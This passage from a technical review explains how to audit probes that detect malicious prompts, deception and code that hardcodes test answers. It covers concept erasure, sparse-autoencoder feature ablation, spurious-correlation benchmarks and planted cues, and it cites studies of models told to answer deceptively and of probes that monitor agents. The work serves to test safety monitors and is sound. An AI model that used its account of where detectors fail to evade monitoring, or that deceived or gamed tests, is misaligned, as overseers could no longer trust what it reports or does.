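A nonlinear classifier may still recover a label after linear erasure. After Ravfogel and colleagues reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gendered words to 49.3%, a small neural network still got 85.0% right. After Mean Projection, the network's accuracy was 81.6%. In the two-dimensional example, the edit removes all information about the class only because both classes have the same noise. If harmful prompts varied more than harmless ones along (1, −1), a classifier could flag points far from zero on either side as harmful, even though both classes would average zero.

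Some erasers also target nonlinear information, and *MANCE* (2026) describes two. One repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and moves the activations towards its decision boundary. The other expands the activations into many nonlinear features and projects out those that best predict the label. *LEACE* reports that earlier nonlinear erasers worked against the type of classifier they were designed for but did not generalise well to others. It conjectures that blocking every nonlinear classifier without damaging the activations is infeasible unless we know in detail how the data was generated.

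*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a linear score can have an AUROC above 0.5 when the class means are equal, because AUROC measures ranking rather than expected convex loss. Suppose harmless prompts always score 0, while harmful ones score 1 three-quarters of the time and −3 otherwise. Both classes average 0, but a harmful prompt outranks a harmless one 75% of the time. A new logistic regression would give every prompt the same score, so its AUROC would be 0.5 and the auditor could miss that the original score is still informative.

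He and colleagues also note that a new logistic probe must have an AUROC of 0.5 on the examples used to fit LEACE, because LEACE makes the class means equal on those examples. That result is therefore not evidence that the erasure worked. The auditor needs separate examples for fitting LEACE, training the new probe and testing that probe.

Erasing a shortcut is harder when it correlates with the property that the detector should find. Suppose 80% of role-play prompts and 20% of other prompts are deceptive. Let m₁ and m₀ be the mean activations of deceptive and honest prompts after an edit. If, within each class, the edit has given role-play prompts the same mean as other prompts, then role-play prompts average 0.8m₁ + 0.2m₀ and the others average 0.2m₁ + 0.8m₀. These averages differ by 0.6(m₁ − m₀), so a linear probe can still predict role-play across both classes together unless m₁ = m₀,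 in which case the edit has erased deception too.

He and colleagues proved that this conflict arises whenever a binary shortcut and a binary label are associated. LEACE gives activations with and without the shortcut the same overall mean, so it must either erase the linear signal for the label or leave the shortcut readable within the classes. In four image models, they found that information about the erased attribute remained within the classes after LEACE. Their alternative edit removes the difference in means separately within each class, but then the label still helps predict the shortcut overall. An auditor who projects dataset identity out of a malicious-prompt detector's activations faces the same choice, and should test whether a new probe can identify the dataset within the harmful prompts and within the harmless ones.

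## Removing sparse-autoencoder features

Projecting out a direction shows how much a detector depends on it, but the auditor may not know what the direction represents. An SAE feature is easier to interpret because the auditor can look up the texts that activate it most. By removing features, the auditor can count the cues a detector needs, and can read those texts to judge whether the cues are shallow.

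An SAE rewrites a list of activations h as

h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c + e,

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is its direction, c is a constant and e is the reconstruction error, the part of h that the SAE fails to reproduce. If a linear probe has weights w, feature i adds fᵢ(w·dᵢ) to the probe's score. Setting the feature to zero removes exactly that amount, as long as the auditor leaves e in place.

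The test follows the same steps as any ablation curve, but the units removed are features. The auditor runs the SAE on labelled examples, ranks the features by how much they contribute to the detector's score, and sets more and more of the top ones to zero. In an added step, the auditor reads the texts that activate the top features most and judges whether each feature is relevant to the task.

The ranking should account for how active each feature is. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) multiplies w·dᵢ by the difference between the feature's average strength in the two classes. Suppose one feature has w·d = 3 and an average strength of 5 on both harmful and harmless prompts, while another has w·d = 0.5 and averages 4 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones. The first gets an importance of 0 and the second gets 2, although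 ranking by weight alone would put the first higher. When removing a feature that is often active, it is safer to replace its strength with the mean than with zero, but for rarely active features the two values are nearly the same.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the two kinds of ranking. They told the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge factual statements deceptively, answering "True" or "False", and used a linear probe that predicts from the model's activations whether each statement is true. They then removed 16 features from the running model. Removing the features most closely aligned with the probe's weights changed the model's answer on 6.1% of statements. Removing features selected by also considering their strengths changed 17.6%, and removing random features changed 0.8%. The second selection also moved the probe's score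 more than twice as far as the first, and the two selections shared only three features.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, introduced a version of this procedure called SHIFT, in which a person decides which features to remove. They tested it on Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies with labels for profession and gender. From it they drew two sets:

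- The ambiguous set contains only male professors and female nurses.
- The balanced set contains equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

They trained a linear classifier on the activations of a small language model, Pythia-70M, to tell professors from nurses in the ambiguous set. In that set, gender predicts the label perfectly, as "How to" does in the earlier example.

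Marks and colleagues had trained SAEs on several components of every layer of the model. They estimated how much zeroing each feature would change the classifier's error on the ambiguous set, and 67 features passed their threshold. For each of these, they read the passages that activated it most in a general text collection and the words whose probability changed most when they removed it. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession. Some of these promoted female-associated language in biographies of women.

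They then set the 55 features to zero in the running model. The language model is part of this classifier, so the edit also changes what its later layers compute. The table gives results on the balanced set. The gender column shows how often the classifier predicted the profession that was paired with the person's gender in the ambiguous set, and the last column gives the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

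| | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on the balanced set | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Let a be the classifier's accuracy on people who fit the training pattern (male professors and female nurses) and b its accuracy on everyone else. The profession column equals (a + b)/2 and the gender column equals (a + 1 − b)/2. For the original classifier, a is 99.3% and b is 24.5%, so it mostly followed gender when gender and profession conflicted. Removing the features lowered a to 92.5% and raised b to 84.5%.

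Retraining used only the ambiguous set, so the classifier could have learned gender again from any trace that remained. But it did about as well as one trained on balanced data. A high score after retraining is a good result here, because the classifier's performance on the balanced set shows that it now relies on profession.

Removing neurons improved profession accuracy less than removing features did. Marks and colleagues used labels from the balanced set to find the 55 neurons, or individual activations, that contributed most to predicting gender. Removing these raised profession accuracy only to 75.5%. They had also planned to select neurons by human judgement, but abandoned this because almost none were interpretable. When they used the same labels to pick 55 features, profession accuracy was 88.5%, the same as with features chosen by human judgement, but accuracy in the worst group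 was only 62.9%.

SHIFT doesn't require the auditor to know the shortcut in advance. But Marks and colleagues chose the gender shortcut before they judged the features, so their test was not blind. The experiment also shows that there can be more features than cues, since many of the 55 features were aspects of one cue, gender.

### Scoring the removal of a shortcut

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for comparing SAEs, include an automated version of SHIFT called spurious correlation removal. Its score is

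S = (A_ablated − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base).

A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy on balanced data, A_ablated is its accuracy after the features are gone, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended label. A score of 0 means no improvement and 1 means that the ablation closed the whole gap. Applied to the SHIFT results above, the formula gives

S = (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86.

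The 55 neurons would score 0.44.

The automated test needs no human judge. It trains a separate probe to predict the shortcut, ranks features by their contribution to that probe, and removes between 5 and 500 of them from a single SAE. It uses four pairs of professions, with gender as the shortcut, and four pairs of product categories, with review sentiment as the shortcut.

Scores on this test can be much lower than 0.86. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran it five times on a widely used SAE with about 65,000 features for the model Gemma-2-2B. The average score was 0.174 after removing ten features (standard deviation 0.008 between runs) and 0.351 after removing 500 (standard deviation 0.022). Even removing 500 features closed only about a third of the gap. These results can't be compared directly with SHIFT's because the models, SAEs and selection methods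 differ.

A low score may mean either that the shortcut is still present in other features or that the ablation removed the intended signal along with it. Reporting how often predictions match the shortcut, as in the gender column above, helps distinguish the two. If the match rate stays high, the shortcut remains. If it falls to chance and accuracy stays low, the ablation has probably damaged the intended signal.

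Chanin advises against using the score to compare SAEs at all. On synthetic data with known true features, an SAE that perfectly recovered its share of them scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs when the test removed ten features. When it removed 500, SAEs that matched the true features better tended to score worse (correlation −0.64). One possible reason is that only the shortcut's feature needs to be removed from a perfect SAE, so removing hundreds more can only damage other information. The accuracies used to compute the score can still help an auditor examine one detector, but a high score is weak evidence that the SAE is good.

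### Concentrated and distributed reliance

An ablation curve over features can show whether a detector relies on a handful of them or on hundreds. Tatsat and Shater (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Black Box* on probes that monitor AI agents. Before each step, the probe predicts whether the agent needs a tool, such as a function that downloads market data. Its inputs are SAE features from the agent's language model, either GPT-OSS 20B or Gemma 3 27B. The probes were right 75.3% of the time for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma.

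Tatsat and Shater set the top features to zero on ten steps per model, without retraining the probe.

| Model | Features removed | Decisions changed | Average change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 5 | 3 of 10 | 0.236 |
| GPT-OSS | 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.431 |
| GPT-OSS | 20 | 4 of 10 | 0.384 |
| Gemma | 50 | 0 of 10 | 0.031 |
| Gemma | 100 | 0 of 10 | 0.058 |
| Gemma | 200 | 1 of 10 | 0.146 |

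Removing random features had a negligible effect. Tatsat and Shater conclude that the GPT-OSS probe relies on a more concentrated signal than the Gemma probe.

Ten steps are far too few to be confident of this. Fisher's exact test gives about a 30% chance of a gap at least as large as 4 of 10 versus 1 of 10 if the true rates were equal. The changes in probability are consistent with the flips, but they come from the same ten steps.

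Tatsat and Shater also trained the two probes differently. The GPT-OSS probe used 200 features and a lasso penalty, which tends to put the weight on a few features and drop the rest. The Gemma probe used 2,000 features and an elastic-net penalty, which tends to share weight among correlated features. The difference in results could therefore come from the probes rather than the language models. Training both probes with the same penalty and number of features would test this.

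Four of the top five features for GPT-OSS have labels about numbers or measurements, and some of Gemma's have labels such as "punctuation, numbers, list sequences". These features could be surface cues if the steps that needed a tool happened to contain more numbers. But they may also be relevant, because a request for current figures often does need a tool. To tell which, an auditor could test the probes on steps that are full of numbers but need no tool, and on steps that need a tool but contain no numbers.

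Tatsat and Shater edited only the probe's input, so their results concern the monitor, not the agent's own decision to call a tool. They also found that probes trained directly on the activations predicted better on held-out data from the same source, but they prefer features because an operator can inspect them.

### When removing more features has less effect

In the GPT-OSS test, removing 20 features changed the probability slightly less than removing ten. This can happen when some features push the score up and others push it down. Suppose a detector flags prompts that score above zero. Four features contribute 3, 2, −2 and −2 to one prompt's score, and everything else contributes 1. An auditor removes the four features in that order.

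| Features removed | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | Yes |
| 1 | −1 | No |
| 2 | −3 | No |
| 3 | −1 | No |
| 4 | 1 | Yes |

Removing all four features returns the detector to its original classification. An auditor who tested only this combined removal might conclude that none of the features mattered.

Tiwari and colleagues took 126 features that ranked highly both for alignment with the truth probe and for estimated influence on the model's answer, and removed them from the running model in order of importance. The share of answers that changed rose to 0.31 after 96 features were removed, then fell to 0.10 after all 126 were removed. The average margin in favour of "True" fell from 2.28 to 0.10, then recovered to 1.87.

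The model kept giving clear answers, with an average absolute margin between 1.7 and 2.8 throughout, which suggests that the odd curve did not come from a broken model. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the recovery to the lowest-ranked features, which pushed the answer in the opposite direction from the others. The same cancellation could explain why zeroing 100 features hurt Dokme and Vishwanath's video probe less than zeroing ten.

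To avoid being misled, an auditor can test many values of k and draw separate curves for features that raise the score and features that lower it. The number of changed verdicts also doesn't show whether accuracy improved. When Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 of the features from a model that had been told to deceive, 86 of 800 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, so the ablation had biased the model towards "False" without making it more honest.

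### Signal outside the features

Ablating features cannot remove information that a detector uses from the reconstruction error e. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues used, the error made up 1–15% of the variance in the activations. A detector could still rely on it heavily, because a linear probe can put most of its weight on a direction with very little variance, as the probe along (1, 25) did.

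Tiwari and colleagues ran into this problem with a second probe, which detects code that passes visible tests by hardcoding the answers. The SAE's reconstruction kept only 26% of the probe's margin, and the other 74% was in the error. When they removed 50 features and ran the probe on the reconstruction, 32.7% of its predictions changed. When they removed the same features but kept the error, which is part of the probe's normal input, only 2.1% changed.

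Readers could mistake the real probe's flat curve for a sign of robustness, and the steep curve describes a probe that nobody would deploy. Before removing any features, the auditor should therefore run the detector on the reconstruction alone and on the error alone. If it still works well on the error, the features can't fully explain what the detector uses. A detector trained directly on features avoids this problem because its input doesn't include the error, though it may be less accurate.

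### Features that change with the random seed

SAEs trained from different random starting weights can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. The SAEs shared only 30% of their features. TopK, a common design that keeps only the strongest features for each input, depended on the seed more than an older design did.

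Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that reconstructing activations and predicting text depend mostly on the stable features, which reappear across seeds. The unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface forms, so the features for the surface cues an auditor is looking for may be the ones that fail to reappear. But the unstable features reflect low-dimensional structure that does reappear, so removing a group of related features should be more reproducible than removing one.

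Features with similar directions may still have different effects when removed. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) matched features from different seeds by direction, removed each member of a pair separately, and compared the changes in the network's output. A pair passed if the distance between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the network, layer and SAE size, while none passed when Li shuffled the matches. Li studied image networks, so the rates for language models could be quite different.

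Better training may reduce the problem. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) constrains the direction that detects each feature to agree with the direction that writes it back into the activations. This made features more consistent between seeds and nearly eliminated features that never activate, which made up about 20% of a standard SAE with 4,096 features. The shortcut-removal score improved consistently for Pythia-160M, but for Gemma-2-2B standard training did slightly better when few features were active at a time.

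Until SAEs are more consistent, an auditor should repeat the test with at least one SAE trained with another seed. The feature indices will differ, but the curves should have a similar shape and the top features should suggest similar cues.

### Missing and misleading labels

A feature's label is a guess from a few examples, usually the texts that activate it most. Those texts may not represent what the feature does when it activates weakly or on the detector's own data. For example, the label of Dugan and colleagues' "Tom" feature was too broad, because the feature responded to the name only after "Hello".

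A label can also make a feature seem more complete than it is. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues describe features that respond to most words beginning with S but miss an arbitrary 5% of them, because more specific features respond to those words instead. If an auditor removes the main feature, the detector can still recognise the cue in the words that feature missed. Larger SAEs also tend to split one concept into several narrower features. Most SAE designs scored worse on shortcut removal as the number of features grew, even when the test removed more features, and Karvonen and colleagues suspect that splitting is a cause.

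Reading hundreds of features takes time, so researchers often ask a language model to do it. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how closely each feature related to gender or profession, then compared its ratings with their own labels for 60 examples. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. The model often rated related features as unrelated. The researchers had revised its instructions after looking at disagreements on these examples, so agreement on new features could be lower.

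Some features have no clear meaning. In SHIFT, the judge must decide on every feature, but an auditor can put unclear ones in a third category and remove them separately. If performance falls mainly when the unclear features are removed, the test shows how concentrated the detector's reliance is, but not whether its cues are shallow. Fomin's audit of malicious-prompt detectors also depends on interpreting features to identify shortcuts.

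### When the language model changes

An SAE can go out of date when developers train the language model further. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained two models for five rounds, each time on text that the previous version had written. Over the rounds, the original SAEs reconstructed these models' activations increasingly poorly compared with those of models trained on real text. Fine-tuning the SAEs largely repaired the reconstruction. But in Pythia-160M, probes limited to the top few features still did worse than before, even though probes that used all the features recovered.

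Gupte and colleagues explain how this can happen with a simplified SAE. Two perpendicular directions still span the same plane after they are rotated within it, so the reconstruction stays the same. But a cue that lay along one direction can end up halfway between the two. An auditor who repeats an ablation test after a model update could therefore see a flatter curve even if the detector still relies on the same cue.

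Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, repeatedly removed features from DistilGPT-2, a small language model, and retrained it after each removal. The experiment used 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements. Each of the ten cycles removed up to 50 features that were much more active on the false statements, then trained the model for five epochs on false statements only. In every cycle, a score based on the strength of such features dropped after the removal and recovered during training. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 41.5 to 56.5.

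Kapelko concludes that deception is distributed through the model and entangled with its general language ability. The evidence is limited, because training on false statements could produce features that respond to them whether or not any had been removed. The experiment had no control that removed random features, and none that trained the model without removing any. Most of the rise in perplexity came during training, so the narrow training data may have caused it. Kapelko also found that removing the same feature numbers in every cycle failed, because the old SAE no longer described the retrained model. Perplexity reached 120 after the first round of training.

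## Checking the method on datasets with known shortcuts

A flat ablation curve may mean that a classifier does not rely on a few cues, or that the test failed to find or remove them. To tell which, an auditor can first run the test on a classifier known to rely on a particular shortcut. If the test misses that shortcut, a flat curve for the classifier being audited is only weak evidence that it does not rely on a few cues.

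Researchers have built several datasets that suit this purpose. They usually call the shortcuts "spurious correlations", and they call each combination of label and shortcut a group.

### Three datasets and their groups

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, a dataset for telling waterbirds from landbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of each type of bird appear against the matching background, water or land.

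| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell blond hair from dark hair, and the shortcut is gender. About 14% of the 162,770 training images show blond women, but only 1,387 (0.9%) show blond men.

CivilComments is the closest of the three to harm detection. It contains online comments that crowd workers marked as toxic or not, and it lists any identity groups each comment mentions. The version in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models on data that differs from their training data, has 450,000 comments and eight identities, such as female, Muslim and Black. In the training data used by *Striving for data-model efficiency* (2022), 24% of the comments mentioning Muslims were marked toxic, compared with 11% of those mentioning Christians. A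 classifier can therefore gain accuracy by treating the word "Muslim" as a sign of toxicity. Eight identities and two labels make 16 groups, which overlap because a comment can mention several identities.

### Worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst. A classifier that used only the background in Waterbirds would get 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right. Its average accuracy would be 95.0%, but its worst-group accuracy would be 0%, because it would misclassify every landbird on water and every waterbird on land.

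Real networks show the same gap, but smaller. With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues' network had an average accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds but only 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. For CivilComments, *WILDS* reports 92.2% and 56.0%.

A classifier can have low worst-group accuracy for reasons other than the shortcut. Most comments in CivilComments are not toxic, so classifiers tend to miss toxic ones whatever they mention. *WILDS* reports that worst-group accuracy rose to 69.2% when a model was trained on equal shares of toxic and non-toxic comments, without using the identity labels. False alarms are better evidence of the shortcut. Another model, trained to do well on both classes, wrongly flagged 27.8% of the non-toxic comments that mention Black people and 7.4% of those that mention Christians. This difference may still be partly because the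 comments that mention Black people are harder to judge.

Small groups also make the measure noisy. In a test sample of 20,000 comments, *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) counted only 146 in the Black identity group. If a quarter of those were toxic, an accuracy of 60% on the toxic comments would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

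The classifier must also use the shortcut. In the language inference data that Ravuru and Srivastava used, the odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", but neither of their models relied on this pattern. An ablation test that found no effect from it would be correct, so the auditor should first change the cue directly and confirm that the classifier's answers change.

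### Training for the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues tried to close the gap with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Ordinary training minimises the average error over all examples, while group DRO minimises the average error in whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max over g of (average loss in group g),

where θ stands for the network's weights. At first this made no difference on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy stayed at 41.1%. The network had already fitted nearly every training example in every group, so there was almost no training error left to reduce. With a strong penalty on large weights, which prevented such a close fit, group DRO reached 86.7%. Ordinary training with the same penalty reached 37.8%.

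A network can memorise the exceptions to its shortcut. On the training images, the ordinary network was at least 99.9% accurate even in its worst group. An auditor running an ablation test should therefore draw the curve on new examples.

### A feature that the network has learned but hardly uses

Later work found that much of the problem lay in the network's last layer, which combines the learned features into a prediction. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks in the ordinary way, then replaced only that layer with a logistic regression fitted on a small set of examples, with equal numbers from each group.

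| | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The new layer could only reweight features the network already had, so the network must have learned features of the birds themselves. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that group DRO also helps mainly by weighting features better in the last layer, rather than by learning better features.

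Kirichenko and colleagues also effectively ran an ablation test. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird to different degrees, then replaced the backgrounds in the test images with plain grey and tested the networks without retraining them.

| Background matches bird in training | Worst group, ordinary test | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
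| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

Removing the shortcut raised worst-group accuracy, and the gain was largest where the shortcut had been strongest. But worst-group accuracy also fell to 75.2% on ordinary images for a network trained only on grey backgrounds. That network could not have learned the link between bird and background from its training images, so unfamiliar or distracting backgrounds can cause a similar gap.

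They also studied images with a simple cue in the top half, a handwritten 0 or 1, and a harder one in the bottom half. When the two cues always agreed in training, the networks used only the digit on top and had 0% accuracy in the worst group. A new logistic regression trained on the same features could still predict the harder cue accurately when it was another digit or an item of clothing. Blacking out the top half was a biased ablation, because a blank area looks more like a 1 than a 0.

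### What this means for frozen and refit curves

A small example shows why removing a shortcut can either raise or lower accuracy. Suppose a probe for harmful prompts reads an intended feature and a cue. The feature averages 1 on harmful prompts and −1 on harmless ones, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The cue is 1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time in each class, independently of that noise. If the two classes are equally common, the most accurate probe uses the score

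2 × feature + 2.94 × cue,

where 2.94 is ln(0.95/0.05), and flags prompts that score above zero.

| | Cue agrees with label | Cue conflicts with label | Ordinary test set | Balanced test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 99.3% | 31.9% | 96.0% | 65.6% |
| Cue set to zero | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

On an ordinary test set, the frozen curve falls by 12 points when the auditor removes the cue. On a test set where the cue agrees with the label half the time, removing it raises accuracy by 18 points. On a test set with an agreement rate between these two, accuracy could barely change. Separate curves for prompts where the cue agrees with the label and prompts where it conflicts would show the reliance on all three test sets.

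Refitting this probe on balanced data, without removing any features, also gives 84.1%, because the cue no longer predicts the label. Last-layer retraining likewise changes the training examples instead of removing features. Like any refit, it shows what a new classifier could do, not what the deployed one relies on. If the detector is a probe, though, retraining it on a small balanced set may be an easy fix.

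### Later results, mainly on text

Last-layer retraining is a less complete solution than its early results suggested. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested it on medical and other data and concluded that it can improve performance on the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) found that last-layer retraining did substantially worse on coloured digits when the make-up of a small group changed between training and testing.

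The older datasets remain in wide use. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) evaluates on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, with worst-group accuracy as its main measure. Newer methods for text aim to work without group labels. Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model propose surface patterns in CivilComments, then used those patterns in place of the identity labels to build balanced groups. Retraining the last layer on these groups raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa.

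Six of the ten patterns contained identity words, and together they covered six of the eight identities. A simpler search for the ten single words most associated with a label found only insults. An auditor who ranks words this way before an ablation test could miss the identity words that cause false alarms, because they would rank far below insults, which are often good evidence of toxicity.

On language inference, retraining the last layer lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points without making the model more robust. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that a new last layer cannot reweight syntactic patterns spread across three labels. The failure of such retraining is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks the intended information. In their tests, using LEACE to erase the directions for the surface patterns raised BERT's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments to 65.4%, but lowered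 its ordinary accuracy on language inference by about 15 points.

### Removing SAE features from CLIP

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE ablation on Waterbirds and CelebA. CLIP matches images with text and classifies a picture by choosing the closest description. For CelebA, the paper reversed the usual task, so CLIP had to identify gender, with blond hair as the shortcut.

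The researchers removed a feature, by setting it to zero, if its average strength on images with the cue exceeded its average on images without the cue by more than a threshold, τ. For each layer, they tried values of τ from 0.000001 to 1 on validation images and chose among them in two ways. In the strict setting, they looked for the best overall and worst-group accuracy together. In the relaxed setting, they put the worst group first and allowed accuracy in other groups to fall by up to 4%.

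| Best layer in each setting | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 77.8% | 92.8% | 22.4% | 68.8% |
| Strict | 81.1% | 93.6% | 24.6% | 69.0% |
| Relaxed | 86.7% | 94.7% | 36.6% | 70.1% |

The 4% was only a limit, and average accuracy rose in all of these runs. Removing random features changed worst-group accuracy by about one point at most. Removing individual neurons selected the same way raised worst-group accuracy to at most 80.6% on CelebA and had no effect on Waterbirds.

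The smaller gains are fragile. The CelebA percentages are consistent with 180 test images per group. If that is the group size, the strict setting corrected only six more images in the worst group. The table also shows the best result from up to 12 layers and several SAEs, which favours the method.

Whether CLIP relies on the background in Waterbirds is not fully known, because it never trained on the dataset's skewed images. It might do badly on waterbirds on land because of the background, or because it is poor at recognising those species. Even with the relaxed setting, it misclassified nearly two-thirds of these birds. Results on text can be weaker still. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) found that removing 20 gender features closed at most about 7% of the gap on Bias in Bios.

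A lower τ removes more features, so each threshold gives one point on an ablation curve. Joseph and colleagues report results only for the thresholds they chose. The whole curve would show whether the gains came from a few features or from hundreds.

### Limits of the benchmarks

A single two-valued cue, such as land or water, is much simpler than the cues in most real data. *WILDS* reports an experiment on CivilComments, where identities overlap, that used four training groups defined by toxicity and mentions of Black identity. Accuracy rose slightly on comments that mention Black people but fell on some others, including non-toxic comments that mention LGBTQ people. A test that finds one planted cue could still miss a combination of weaker ones.

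Data for real detectors also seldom has group labels. Approximate labels can help with training. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with whether the person wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes, group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original groups. Ravuru and Srivastava's patterns can also replace labels, but only for cues that a short program can detect. They point out that this excludes topic and style, which are common shortcuts in detectors of harm and deception. For malicious prompts, the source dataset can serve as a rough group label, and holding out whole datasets tests whether a detector relies on it.

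### Planting a cue in the auditor's own data

An auditor can avoid some of these limits by adding a known cue to the detector's own training data. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) set out a protocol of this kind for text classifiers, using artificial words as shortcuts to test methods that rank words by importance. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) built a text dataset with less extreme shortcuts whose effect is known. For a detector of harmful prompts, the procedure could be:

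1. Choose a harmless cue that is absent from the data, such as the closing line "Sent from my phone".
2. Add it at random to a share r of the harmful prompts and 1 − r of the harmless ones.
3. Train detectors at several values of r, including 50%, where the cue carries no information. Use several random seeds for each.
4. Add the line to some test prompts and delete it from others, to measure how much each detector relies on it.
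5. Run the ablation test without telling the person who interprets it what the cue is.

The earlier two-part probe shows what to expect if the planted cue has only two values and the rest of the prompt acts as the intended feature.

| Cue matches label (r) | Ordinary accuracy | After removing cue | Cue agrees | Cue conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 60% | 84.6% | 84.1% | 88.5% | 78.7% |
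| 75% | 87.3% | 84.1% | 93.9% | 67.4% |
| 90% | 93.0% | 84.1% | 98.2% | 46.1% |
| 95% | 96.0% | 84.1% | 99.3% | 31.9% |

Weak cues are easy to miss on an ordinary curve. At r = 60%, removing the cue lowers accuracy by only 0.5 points, and with 1,000 test prompts the standard error of that drop is about 0.7. But accuracy differs by 9.8 points between prompts where the cue agrees with the label and prompts where it conflicts, with a standard error of about 2.4. Because the auditor placed the cue at random, this gap can't come from one set of prompts being harder. The weakest cue that the test reliably finds is a rough measure of its sensitivity. If the test ranks the cue highly at r = 50%, it is producing false alarms.

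A cue can also be weak because it is rare. *Hide and Seek* (2026) varied the share of training images with a coloured block from 0% to 100%. Each class had its own block colour, and the colour always matched the image's class. Classifiers relied on the block more as it became more common. The study then checked whether explanation methods showed that the classifiers were using the real content less.

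How the auditor tunes the detectors also affects the result. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that choosing settings by ordinary validation accuracy produced models that relied strongly on the planted cue. When the cue was simple, such as background brightness, the models relied on it almost exclusively. The auditor should therefore tune the detectors with planted cues the same way as the real one.

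Planting known shortcuts can show whether a method detects some types of cue better than others. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) tested a method for measuring whether a classifier relies on an image or its accompanying text. The researchers planted markers in images and a line beginning "Site:" in text, and kept only cases in which the classifier followed the shortcut. The method flagged every case with an image marker but only 73.8% of those with a text marker. It raised no false alarms, although the test used at most 15 inputs per group.

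An auditor should therefore plant cues that resemble the suspected ones. A fixed closing line is easy to remove by deleting words, while a style that runs through the whole prompt is much harder to remove. Planting several overlapping cues would test whether the curve falls slowly when it should. These checks require training new detectors, so an auditor who can't retrain the real one has to use a substitute, which may rely on different cues.

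## Worked audit of malicious-prompt detectors

When nobody has planted the cues, an auditor has to find them. Two studies looked for such cues in malicious-prompt detectors. Wang and colleagues rewrote the prompts their detectors read, while Fomin held whole datasets out of training and then removed parts of the detectors' input.

### Unfamiliar prompts

Wang and colleagues trained probes on seven language models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe used the last layer's activations at the prompt's last token. They trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset, taking at most 500 prompts from each and holding out 20% of the prompts for testing. Every probe classified more than 98% of its held-out prompts correctly.

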